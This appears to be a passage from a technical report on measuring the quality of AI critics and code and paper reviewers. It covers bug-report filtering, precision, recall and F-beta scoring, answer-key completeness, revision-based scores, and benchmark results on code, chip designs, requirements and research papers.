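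Half of the false reports came from a pool that AnyPoC had already rejected, which biases the results in its favour. AnyPoC did about as well on false reports from other people, rejecting 40 of 48 with Claude Code and 47 of 48 with Codex. However, it also rejected 19 of the 48 true reports from other people with Claude Code and 21 with Codex, so requiring a demonstration would have lost about 40% of those bugs.

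AnyPoC and three researchers reduced about 2,700 candidate reports on 12 large programs to 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 of them and had not yet responded about the other 13.

#### Anthropic's confirmation rate

The largest published count comes from Anthropic (2026), whose dashboard lists 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities found by Claude models up to 2 November. Outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. That figure includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate may be lower among the unreviewed candidates if the firms received the more promising ones first. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, although Anthropic had sent more than half of those reports without outside review.

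Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, doubts an earlier version of this rate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings in Anthropic's public ledger and only 202 fixed ones. The withdrawn and duplicate entries are weak evidence that the findings were false, because Anthropic may withdraw an entry when the issue was already known or when an edit created a new entry (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

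A reproduced failure shows that a bug exists, but someone still has to judge how much it matters. In Garrity's comparison of findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

### When reproduction misleads

A demonstration can run successfully without supporting the claim it is meant to prove. Baxevanis describes crashes that occur only in a version built for debugging, not in the one users run. Other demonstrations rely on a hand-built internal value that no real input could produce, because earlier checks would reject it. In formal verification, where software checks a mathematical proof about a program, the proof may be valid but the statement so trivial that it would hold whatever the program did.

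Generated tests can also be wrong about what the code should do. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, had an agent write tests of general properties, such as that a sorted list is in order. A tool then searched for inputs that violated those properties. The agent produced 984 bug reports on popular Python packages, but only 56% of the 50 reports the researchers reviewed were valid. In one report, the agent assumed that a function for calculating Easter should always return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that it was working as intended, because the dates came from a different calendar.

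Asking Claude to score the reports helped, and 86% of the top-scoring reports were valid. Having a model read the reports can therefore still be useful after a test has failed, because the test itself may be wrong. In Farrag's retest, at least five reversals depended on malformed inputs that the functions were never meant to handle.

A failed reproduction doesn't prove that the code is sound, because some bugs need rare timing, special hardware or a long sequence of individually valid steps. *FM-Agent* (2026), which looks for bugs in large systems, marks a suspected bug "unconfirmed" if a set number of generated tests don't trigger it, and leaves it out of its report.

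Whether to drop such a finding depends on how likely it was to be true before testing. With Codex, AnyPoC rejected 34% of true reports and 96% of false ones. If half of the incoming reports are true, about 26% of the rejected ones still describe real bugs. That is above the 13% threshold calculated earlier for a serious security flaw that takes two hours to check, so somebody should review the rejected reports. If only a tenth of the incoming reports are true, the share falls to about 4%, and the team can reasonably drop the rejected reports.

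### Papers, arguments and essays

Objections to an essay can rarely be tested by running code, but many depend on a quotation, which a program can search for. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collects scientists' assessments of AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, including five complaints about misquoted or invented passages. One AI reviewer attributed a term to a paper, but the scientist couldn't find it anywhere in the text or supplement. A simple search would have caught this mistake, but not another in which the reviewer compared sentences about two different parts of a process.

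Quotation rules can also prevent a filter from dismissing objections too easily. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model check criticisms from human peer reviews against the papers. To declare a criticism refuted, the model had to quote at least eight words from the paper, and a program downgraded the verdict if it couldn't find the quote. To uphold a complaint that something was missing, the model had to list the terms it had searched for.

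The model found that the papers clearly refuted 18% of the concrete criticisms it judged from one conference. Some of those criticisms may have been fair when the reviewers wrote them, because the model checked the final papers, which the authors could have revised in response.

Checking an objection to a citation requires reading the cited work. The system in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) selects up to ten important statements that rely on references, then gives a model each statement with the cited paper. The model can use only that paper and chooses one of five verdicts, from "supported" to "contradicted" or "unrelated". A filter could use the same procedure to test a critic's claim that a source doesn't support a sentence.

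*FactReview* (2026) tests the claims in scientific papers by running code where it can, and uses separate checks of the literature, theory and study design for the rest. To check a claim of novelty, for example, a model compares the paper with the closest earlier work and describes what overlaps and what differs. The model can also label the evidence insufficient, so it doesn't have to turn a doubtful objection into a verdict.

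Critics can make some other objections to text testable by being more specific. If a critic says an argument contradicts itself, it can quote the two conflicting passages. If it says a design will fail under heavy use, it can give a load at which a simulation should show the failure. When a critic calls an argument unpersuasive but can't say what would settle the matter, a pipeline can pass the objection to the author as a question, but shouldn't let it block the work.

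## Metrics for the quality of a critique

To tell whether a new prompt or filter has improved a critic, a team has to score its critiques, and the usual scoring methods can disagree widely about the same one. Take an invented review of a 60-line checkout function for an online shop. The answer key, which lists the known faults, has four entries:

| Known fault | Line | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A. Charges the card before checking that the item is in stock | 12 | Critical |
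| B. Accepts the same discount code twice | 30 | High |
| C. Crashes if the delivery note is blank | 41 | Medium |
| D. Names the wrong currency in an error message | 55 | Low |

The critic rejects the code and reports five findings:

| Finding | Line | Confidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The function rounds the card charge down to whole pounds | 15 | 80% | False |
| 2. The discount handling looks unsafe | 33 | 60% | Vague, but points towards fault B |
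| 3. A blank delivery note causes a crash | 41 | 95% | Fault C |
| 4. Customers who collect their order still pay for delivery | 48 | 50% | True, but missing from the key |
| 5. The error message names the wrong currency | 55 | 90% | Fault D |

The critic missed fault A, the worst of the four.

### Scoring the verdict

The simplest method looks only at whether the critic was right to reject the work. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, asked models to judge about 3,800 answers to mathematics, coding and other reasoning questions. Precision is then the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects. The final score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

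F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The checkout review gets full credit, because the code is faulty.

F1 favours critics that reject too much. About 52% of the answers in CriticBench are wrong, so a critic that rejects everything has a precision of 52%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 68%. A critic that tosses a coin has an F1 of 51%. Of the models that Lin and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ever beat 68%.

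*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) closed this loophole for mathematical solutions. The critic must name the first wrong step or declare every step correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. They call this F1 too, but a critic that rejects everything gets 0, because its accuracy on correct solutions is 0. Unlike CriticBench's score, this one doesn't change with the proportion of faulty solutions.

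If each line of the checkout function counted as a step, the review would get no credit, because its earliest objection is to line 15 and the first fault is on line 12. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution calculates x = 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still lead to a wrong answer. But faults in code are often independent, so scoring only the first would ignore most of the review. *MPBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about text and images, scores finding the first error and finding all errors as separate tasks.

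Neither score accounts for the critic's reasons. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques written for CriticBench, and about a third of those with the right verdict were rated low quality.

### Precision, recall and F-beta

Scoring the findings gives more detail. If a finding must describe a known fault to count, only findings 3 and 5 do, so the review has a precision of 2/5, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 44%. F-beta is a version of F1 that can favour either measure:

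F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight, and a β below 1 favours precision. The review scores 48% with a β of 2 and 42% with a β of 0.5. The difference is larger for critics whose precision and recall are further apart. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of β changes the ranking of code-review tools, and its public leaderboard lets users set β.

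None of these figures shows that the review missed the worst fault. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) accounts for this by also weighting findings by severity: 4 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. The four known faults have a total weight of 7.5, and those the review found have a weight of 1.5, so its weighted recall is 20%. Weighting can change which critic scores higher. In the paper's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher F1 than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.365 against 0.343) but a lower severity-weighted F1 (0.485 against 0.543). Weighted precision is harder to define because a false finding has no severity in the answer key. If the critic's own severity label is used instead, any exaggeration in the label affects the score.

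All these scores also measure the critic at a single level of strictness. If the critic attaches a confidence to each finding, testers can plot precision against recall at a series of cut-offs. With a cut-off of 85%, the checkout review keeps only findings 3 and 5. Its recall is still 50%, its precision is 100%, and its F1 rises from 44% to 67%, although the critic is no better at finding faults. Comparing two critics at one cut-off each can therefore favour the one whose cut-off happens to suit the test. Zheng and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for models that score each step numerically. They chose the one with the highest F1 on the easiest set of problems and used it on the harder sets too, where another might have worked better.

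#### F1 and expected cost

Two critics with the same F1 can differ greatly in value. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on 200 pull requests with 1,505 known issues. The table compares two of these reviewers, assuming, as before, that checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent | GLM-4.7 without extra context |
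|---|---|---|
| Precision | 39.9% | 11.3% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 27.6% |
| F1 | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| Known issues found | 152 | 415 |
| Other findings | 229 | 3,257 |
| Net saving if each issue found saves 1 hour | 82 hours | −434 hours |
| Net saving if each issue found saves 16 hours | 2,362 hours | 5,791 hours |

The prolific reviewer is better than the cautious one only if finding an issue saves more than about three hours. F1 can't show this because it doesn't account for time saved or lost.

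Choosing β to match the costs doesn't solve the problem. In terms of counts,

F-beta = (1 + β²) × found ÷ [(1 + β²) × found + β² × missed + false]

so β² is the weight of a miss relative to a false finding. When a fault saves an hour, a miss loses 55 minutes and a false finding loses 15, which gives a β of about 1.9. With that β, the Claude agent scores 12% and GLM-4.7 scores 21%, even though a team would be better off with no reviewer than with GLM-4.7. F-beta measures the faults found relative to the errors made, and a critic that reports nothing always scores 0, however much trouble it saves. A team that can estimate its costs should compare critics on net saving.

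### Matching findings to known faults

Counting matches requires a rule for deciding when a free-text finding and an entry in the key describe the same fault. Kumar and colleagues use two passes:

1. A program compares the file, the line numbers and the type of fault. If the file is the same, the lines are within five of each other and the types are compatible, the finding counts as correct. If no known fault is in that file, it counts as false.
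2. Claude Opus 4.6 decides the remaining cases, in which the file matches but the line or type doesn't. It can accept the finding, reject it or call it a partial match, which earns half a point.

The first pass settles about 70% of cases without using a model, but it doesn't compare the content of the finding with the content of the key. Finding 1 is false, but it is three lines from fault A and both concern logic, so the first pass would credit the critic with catching that critical fault. It would also give the vague finding 2 full credit for fault B. Only finding 4 would reach the model, and nothing in the key matches it.

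| Matching rule | Findings credited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must describe the fault | 3, 5 | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Half a point for a partial match | 3, 5 and half of 2 | 50% | 63% | 56% |
| Full credit for a partial match | 2, 3, 5 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Two-pass method | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 80% | 100% | 89% |

F1 doubles between the first row and the last, so scores from tests with different matching rules aren't comparable. Having a model read every proposed match would catch finding 1 but cost more.

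Scoring also needs a rule for duplicates. If the critic reported the blank-note crash three times and every copy counted as correct, its precision would rise to 4/7. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers, warns about this inflation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) credits each planted error at most once, in the order the findings appear, and counts repeats as false. This discourages repetition but penalizes a harmless duplicate as much as an invented fault.

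### Faults missing from the answer key

Finding 4 is true, but every rule in the table counts it as false. This can happen even when the test uses planted errors, because the original work may have had other faults. *When Does a Second Model Help?* acknowledges that it counts correct reports of such faults as false positives. This lowers the scores of thorough critics more, because they find more of these faults.

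An incomplete answer key can make a critic look much less precise than it is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues started with a key of 391 issues taken from human reviewers' comments on GitHub. They pooled comments from six models, each run in two review systems, and had 80 software engineers check 2,145 of them. At least two engineers assessed each comment, and a core team settled disagreements. This expanded the key to 1,505 issues. A critic that reported exactly those 1,505 issues would have had a precision of only 26% against the original key.

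Pooling also corrects recall, which usually looks too high when the key is incomplete. But a fault that every contributor missed stays out of the key. Pooling can also favour the models that contributed, because the key is more likely to include the kinds of fault they find. All five models that Zhang, Yu and colleagues later tested had contributed.

One round of checking may not be enough to complete the answer key. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues report that they made several independent attempts on the same 50 pull requests, and each found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. The key still lacked 41 concerns that had each been raised by at least three review tools. Some of those may be shared mistakes, so someone has to check them before adding them to the key.

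A cheaper option is to have experts check a random sample of the unmatched findings. If a share u of them are real, then

corrected precision = P + (1 − P) × u

With strict matching, three of the checkout review's findings are unmatched, but one of them is both real and clear. Counting it as correct raises precision from 40% to 60%. Correcting recall is harder because it requires an estimate of the faults that nobody has reported. Bias in the checkers also affects these metrics. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, describes its rates of invented flaws as lower bounds because the model that checks them tends not to reject a claimed flaw, especially a generic one.

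*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) takes the most cautious approach and reports no precision. Its answer key comes from one reference solution to each coding task, and other valid designs can raise valid concerns that the key omits, so a precision figure would be misleading. But without one, a critic that reported every concern it could think of would score very well.

### MetaCritique and its successors

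For most written answers, nobody has made a list of faults. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced a method called MetaCritique that has GPT-4 supply one:

1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review. These serve as references.
2. It splits both critiques into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense by themselves.
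3. For precision, it judges whether each unit of the tested critique is factual, using the reference answer as a guide.
4. For recall, it judges whether the tested critique states or implies each unit of the reference critique.

Precision no longer depends on the list of faults, so a true finding counts as true even if the reference critique omits it. Suppose the checkout review has seven units, because finding 5 splits into three. If only finding 1 is false, precision is 6/7, or 86%. If the reference critique consists of the four known faults, recall is still 50%.

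However, counting units gives more weight to findings that contain more of them, even when the fault is minor. Finding 5 concerns the least important fault but now supplies three of the six correct units. A critic could also raise its precision by adding safe remarks, such as "this function handles payments". In Sun, Li and colleagues' data, model-written critiques averaged 8.1 units and human-written ones averaged 3.3.

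GPT-4's judgments of individual units agreed with the human annotators' 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as those of another student who repeated the task. MetaCritique's F1 also correlated much better with scores based on human judgments (0.84 to 0.89) than GPT-4's simple 1-to-7 rating did (0.39 to 0.51). However, the human scores used the same GPT-4 references and units, so the correlation can't reveal faults that GPT-4 overlooked. Annotators did separately rate the reference critiques, giving them an average of 6.6 out of 7.

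Sun, Li and colleagues consider the recall measure unsuitable for creative work, where many different suggestions can be good and no reference critique could contain them all. The same applies to many objections to an essay's argument.

Later methods still compare critiques with a reference but count different things. *EnGRICH* (2026) counts distinct "key arguments", so repeating a point doesn't raise the score. *CriticGen* (2026) scores a critique's reasons separately from its suggestions. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), where the flaws are in users' questions, gives separate marks for noticing a flaw, explaining it and responding usefully. On that scale, finding 2 would earn credit for noticing fault B but little for explaining it. *EnGRICH* and *CriticGen* also test whether the critique leads to a better answer.

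### Judging a critique by the revision

A critique can be scored without a list of faults by testing the revised answer. In RealCritic, a model critiques a solution and then corrects it, and its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. Half of the original solutions are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score 50%.

Tang and colleagues also report how many wrong answers the critique fixed and how many right ones it spoiled. Critics with the same overall score can differ on both counts. If half the initial answers are right, a critic that fixes 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 30% of the right ones scores 55%, the same as one that fixes 10% and spoils none.

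The same model writes the critique and the correction, so it can ignore the solution and solve the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. Using a separate reviser doesn't remove the problem. If a critique says only that "the discount handling looks unsafe", a strong reviser might reread the function, discover that it accepts a code twice, notice the stock error and fix all four known faults. The critique would get a perfect score despite missing the worst of them. A weaker reviser might fix only the crash and the currency, then break the card charge by acting on finding 1.

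*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the reviser matters by varying the sizes of the critic and the reviser separately, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. On a task of making programs faster, changing the critic moved the success rate by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the reviser moved it by up to 50. Even the smallest critic improved results on that task by 9 to 11 points over revising without one. The largest critic found more errors than the smallest, but the success rate was barely different.

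A strong reviser can also hide bad critiques. Yang, Harris and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse, and found that it had followed a misleading critique in nine. The largest reviser ignored those critiques and kept the original answers, so a score based on its revisions would not have reflected the critiques' errors.

The opposite can happen when a reviser ignores good advice. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising agents on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one, a dedicated reviewer advised a solver. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The dedicated reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the group. But its useful warnings changed the next answer only 34% of the time and led to a repair 5% of the time, compared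 with 94% and 29% in the group. A revision score would therefore have ranked the group first, even though its warnings were less precise.

Running the reviser without a critique shows how much the critique adds. If the strong reviser fixes three of the checkout faults by itself and four with the review, the review accounts for one fix. A generic critique, such as "check this again", would show how much of that gain came from the review's details. The test also has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained one model on relevant critiques, one on critiques of unrelated problems and one on a fixed generic sentence. All three scored between 85.5% and 85.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the base model already scored 85.3%.

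A revision score can distinguish better critiques from worse ones when the reviser needs the help, though this doesn't mean the reviser should be very weak. In *CriticEval* (2024), a 20-billion-parameter model's corrections on tasks with definite answers scored 50.5 points when people wrote the feedback and 10.3 when the model wrote its own. Some of the human feedback may have nearly given away the answer, which also raises a revision score.

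*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAIScore, which is meant to connect each gain to the critique that caused it. A judge model compares the original, the critique and the revision, and assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that aspect improved. Under this rule, the review would get no credit for the fix to the stock error. The method suits essays and research reports, which have no final answer to check, but the result depends on the judge's opinion of what counts as a weakness.

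### Preference ratings and agreement

People can also say which critique they prefer, as the contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques did. This captures clarity and tone, which the other methods mostly leave out. But a rater who hasn't noticed the stock error can't mark the checkout review down for missing it, and may be impressed by the confident claim about rounding. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) collected people's preferences for critiques separately from their preferences for the revised answers, because the critique people prefer may not lead to the better revision.

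Ratings are only as reliable as the raters' agreement, and a raw percentage can flatter it. Two people who each call 90% of findings valid at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa statistic (κ) is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues had experts repeat 125 of their matching model's decisions, and the experts' decisions were the same as the model's in 85.6% of cases. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so κ was 0.71.

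Expert agreement varies with the kind of finding. *ProcessBench* used experts with doctoral-level mathematical training and gave them reference solutions. The first three experts agreed on 96% of the correct solutions to the easiest problems, but on only 48% of the faulty solutions to the hardest. *ProcessBench* left out the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of five experts agreed, so it probably lacks some of the cases that critics would also find hardest.

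In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), which looks for mismatches between software and its documentation, experts voted on whether each of 24 findings was genuine. For the seven findings about matters such as record contents and editable fields, 34 of the 35 votes were yes. For the ten about screens and navigation, the votes split 24 to 24, with two abstentions. A single "correct" label on findings like those ten would mostly reflect who happened to vote, so testers should report such findings separately.

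Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) used two Claude models to classify the objections in AI code reviews, and acknowledges that the models' agreement shows only consistency.

Developers' actions can be used to measure preference without raters. CodeReviewBench counts a suggestion as useful if the developer then addresses the problem, much as Google does with effective false positives. The benchmark, whose authors include employees of two companies that sell review tools, has scored more than 500,000 pull requests this way. By default, it excludes the more than half that showed no human activity after the review, because inactivity could mean that the advice was bad or that nobody read it.

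Recall is defined unusually here, as the share of problems the developer fixed that the tool had mentioned. If the developer of the checkout function fixes only the crash and the currency, the review has 40% precision and 100% recall. The stock error doesn't count as a miss, because the developer overlooked it too. Across 11 tools, rankings by precision agreed fairly well with those from a test that used an expert-written key (rank correlation 0.69), but rankings by F1 did not. A team can therefore use developers' reactions to monitor false alarms, but it needs planted errors or an expert key to learn what its critic misses.

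## Results from test sets and deployed reviewers

A critic's score also depends on what testers give it to review. They mostly use three kinds of material, and each reveals different errors.

| Test material | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work with planted errors | Misses | The errors may be easier to spot than natural ones |
| Work whose faults came to light later | Misses, including faults that human reviewers overlooked | Nobody knows what other faults remain |
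| Correct work | False rejections and false positives | It is hard to find, and some of it turns out to be faulty |

Correct work is the only direct test of whether a critic rejects too much, because any claim of an error there is false. In faulty work, an objection to something other than the known fault may identify a real fault missing from the answer key, so such work provides little evidence about false positives.

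### Planted errors in research papers

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a model insert errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A critic received credit if it quoted the altered passage and a judge model agreed that it had explained the error. The table shows recall on the 24 papers that the most expensive models reviewed.

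| Type of error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% | 35.4% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Broken reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Altered mathematics, such as a flipped sign | 45.8% | 47.3% | 18.8% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% | 26.5% |

OpenAIReview is an open-source system that checks a paper passage by passage against a running summary of its definitions and claims. The summary can reveal that a passage conflicts with something several pages earlier, but it doesn't help much with a wrong sign in a single equation. Reviewer3, a commercial system, makes only a few high-priority comments per paper, so recall probably understates its value.

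Nguyen and colleagues don't report precision, because only an expert could tell whether a comment on an unaltered passage describes a real fault, so the number of false findings that came with the 71.6% is unknown. In a separate test on conference papers, the best OpenAIReview configuration averaged 19 comments per paper, compared with 3.7 for the best single-prompt critic.

The researchers paired papers that had done well, judging by citations, awards or review scores, with papers that had done badly. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, which suggests that its comments aren't random. But a critic could make many false objections and still pass this test, as long as it made more comments on the weaker papers.

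The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors and found that 33 were real errors, two weren't errors and five were ambiguous. Many of the doubtful ones were changes to numbers, which may partly explain the low recall on altered mathematics. Models also wrote and screened the errors, so they may be errors that models can easily detect.

### Planted bugs and real bugs compared

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether planted bugs are easier to find than real ones in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug from a code-writing model, and a version with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. Twelve models reviewed every version without running the code. They missed the bug in 28 of 504 reviews of code with real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 reviews of code with planted bugs (1.8%).

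One possible explanation, according to Mahmud, is that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. The kind of bug did not affect false rejections, because the correct modules were the same in both cases.

Modules labeled as buggy need careful checking too. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of correct and buggy modules, but in six pairs the "buggy" module worked correctly and failed its test only because of a quirk in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the apparent misses. Until Mahmud removed them, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator.

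### Results on correct work

The main test in *RTLReviewBench* uses the remaining 114 pairs. The critic sees a specification and one module and decides whether the module meets the specification. The last column of the table applies the published rates to a more typical workload, in which 10 of every 100 modules are buggy.

| Model | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted | Share of rejections that are wrong, 10 buggy in 100 |
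|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 84% |

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so a test on buggy modules alone would barely have separated them. Their false-rejection rates ran from 2% to 59%. Haiku had the lowest rate, 2%, but it rejected only two correct modules, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%.

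The models rejected correct modules mainly because they misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements about timing or style, or objected to legal syntax from a newer version of the language. All twelve models got the same module wrong, whose specification turned out to conflict with the reference design.

#### Reasons before verdicts

Mahmud's standard prompt required the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, the explanation contradicted the verdict. Gemma 4, for example, approved a circuit, then wrote that it was buggy because it computed XOR instead of XNOR.

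Asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points in three of the weaker models. Telling models to trace the logic step by step raised accuracy further, but only when the reasoning came before the verdict. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it made fewer false rejections. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules.

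When a model rejected a buggy module, it identified the actual defect 94% of the time. The exception was Llama, which rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

#### Requirements documents

These critics were strict, but critics of other material can be lenient. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to assess engineering requirements, such as those for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems experts had identified, with a false-alarm rate of 11%.

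That gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.65 by the signal-detection formulas. The pooled rates for Mahmud's twelve models give a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of −0.5. The models reviewing requirements were therefore worse than Mahmud's at telling good work from bad, and less inclined to object.

The critics almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect. This is probably because a hardware module can be checked against its specification, whereas judging whether a requirement is necessary takes understanding the purpose of the whole system. A team reviewing essays or plans shouldn't assume its critic will err in the same direction as a code reviewer.

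### Faults that came to light later

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started from bugs that developers had already fixed in open-source Python projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then asked critics to review that pull request. Their main test has 174 cases.

The best critics, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs when they could revise their own reviews (33.0% and 33.7%). The share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini. Both models found nearly half of the high-severity bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

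Judge models rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The share of useful comments is therefore not enough to judge a reviewer. The "useful" category also includes style suggestions, so it is looser than precision as defined in this report.

These recall figures may be somewhat high. Before the test, a model removed bugs it classified as impossible to infer from the code, and it may have removed the subtlest detectable bugs too. The judges are also imperfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three developers on 72% of the 60 reviews they checked, though the developers often disagreed with one another.

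Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built an answer key from faults that human reviewers had raised, and left out any pull request that later turned out to have introduced a bug. Excluding those pull requests makes the key more complete, but it also removes the cases where human reviewers missed something, which are the ones where a critic could help most.

Their 2,269 tasks follow pull requests through several rounds of review, so a critic must also track which faults the developer has already fixed. Models did worse in later rounds, partly because they forgot earlier faults or confused them with new ones. A single-round test can't reveal this kind of false positive.

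#### Precision and recall together

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports precision and recall on 200 pull requests. The comparison isn't neutral, because the paper introduces a tool of the same name, but it shows how much precision and recall can differ between two operating points.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview with Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9% | 20.0% | about 3 |
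| Claude Code, configuration with the highest recall | 7.2% | 28.9% | 23 |

The published rates imply that Claude Code found roughly 100 more known issues and made about 3,900 more comments. That is one extra issue for every 38 extra comments, or about 3%, far below the 21% threshold worked out earlier for an ordinary bug. Some of the other comments may describe real faults missing from the answer key, but about eight in every 38 extra comments would have to be right for them to be worth reading.

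OpenCodeReview gets its higher precision partly from a separate filter that removes comments the changed code directly contradicts, but it missed four out of five known issues.

### AI and human reviews of papers

Research papers have no tests to run, so *PRISM* pools the flaws that human and AI reviewers raise and has a model check each one against the paper. It covers 600 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The table shows the share of the pooled flaws that appeared in each kind of review.

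| Reviewer | Critical flaws | Minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| Human reviews | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 had high recall without a high rate of invented flaws. The checking model rejected about 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 raised, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer, which found far fewer critical flaws. Both rates are lower bounds because the checker tended to accept claimed flaws.

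That reluctance can also inflate the recall of a reviewer that raises many flaws, because doubtful ones stay in the pool. Suppose a human review raises three valid flaws and an AI review raises six different ones. The pool then has nine flaws, so the human review's recall is 33% and the AI review's is 67%. These are much like the recalls in the table, although the AI review found none of the human's flaws. If two of the AI's six flaws weren't real, a strict checker would remove them, leaving seven in the pool and recalls of 43% and 57%.

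Twenty experienced researchers rechecked flaws from 30 papers and agreed with the model 77% of the time about whether a flaw was valid. Reviewer2 also had the highest recall when two stronger models did the checking. The finding that Reviewer2 raises more valid flaws than a human review is therefore fairly secure, but the size of its lead is less certain.

Human reviews mentioned a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, a difference of about 5 percentage points. None of the five AI systems showed a significant difference. This doesn't prove that people are better at recognizing a fatal flaw, because the human reviews had influenced the conferences' decisions. The paper still recommends using Reviewer2 to scan for flaws and leaving the verdict to people.

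### Sashiko, the Linux kernel reviewer

Sashiko reviews patches (proposed changes) sent to the Linux kernel's mailing lists. Kernel developers often label a repair with a "Fixes:" tag that names the change that caused the problem, so testers can use these tags to collect real faults. According to the announcement quoted in *The Sashiko patch-review system*, Sashiko running on Gemini 3.1 Pro found 53% of 1,000 recent faults, all of which human reviewers had missed.

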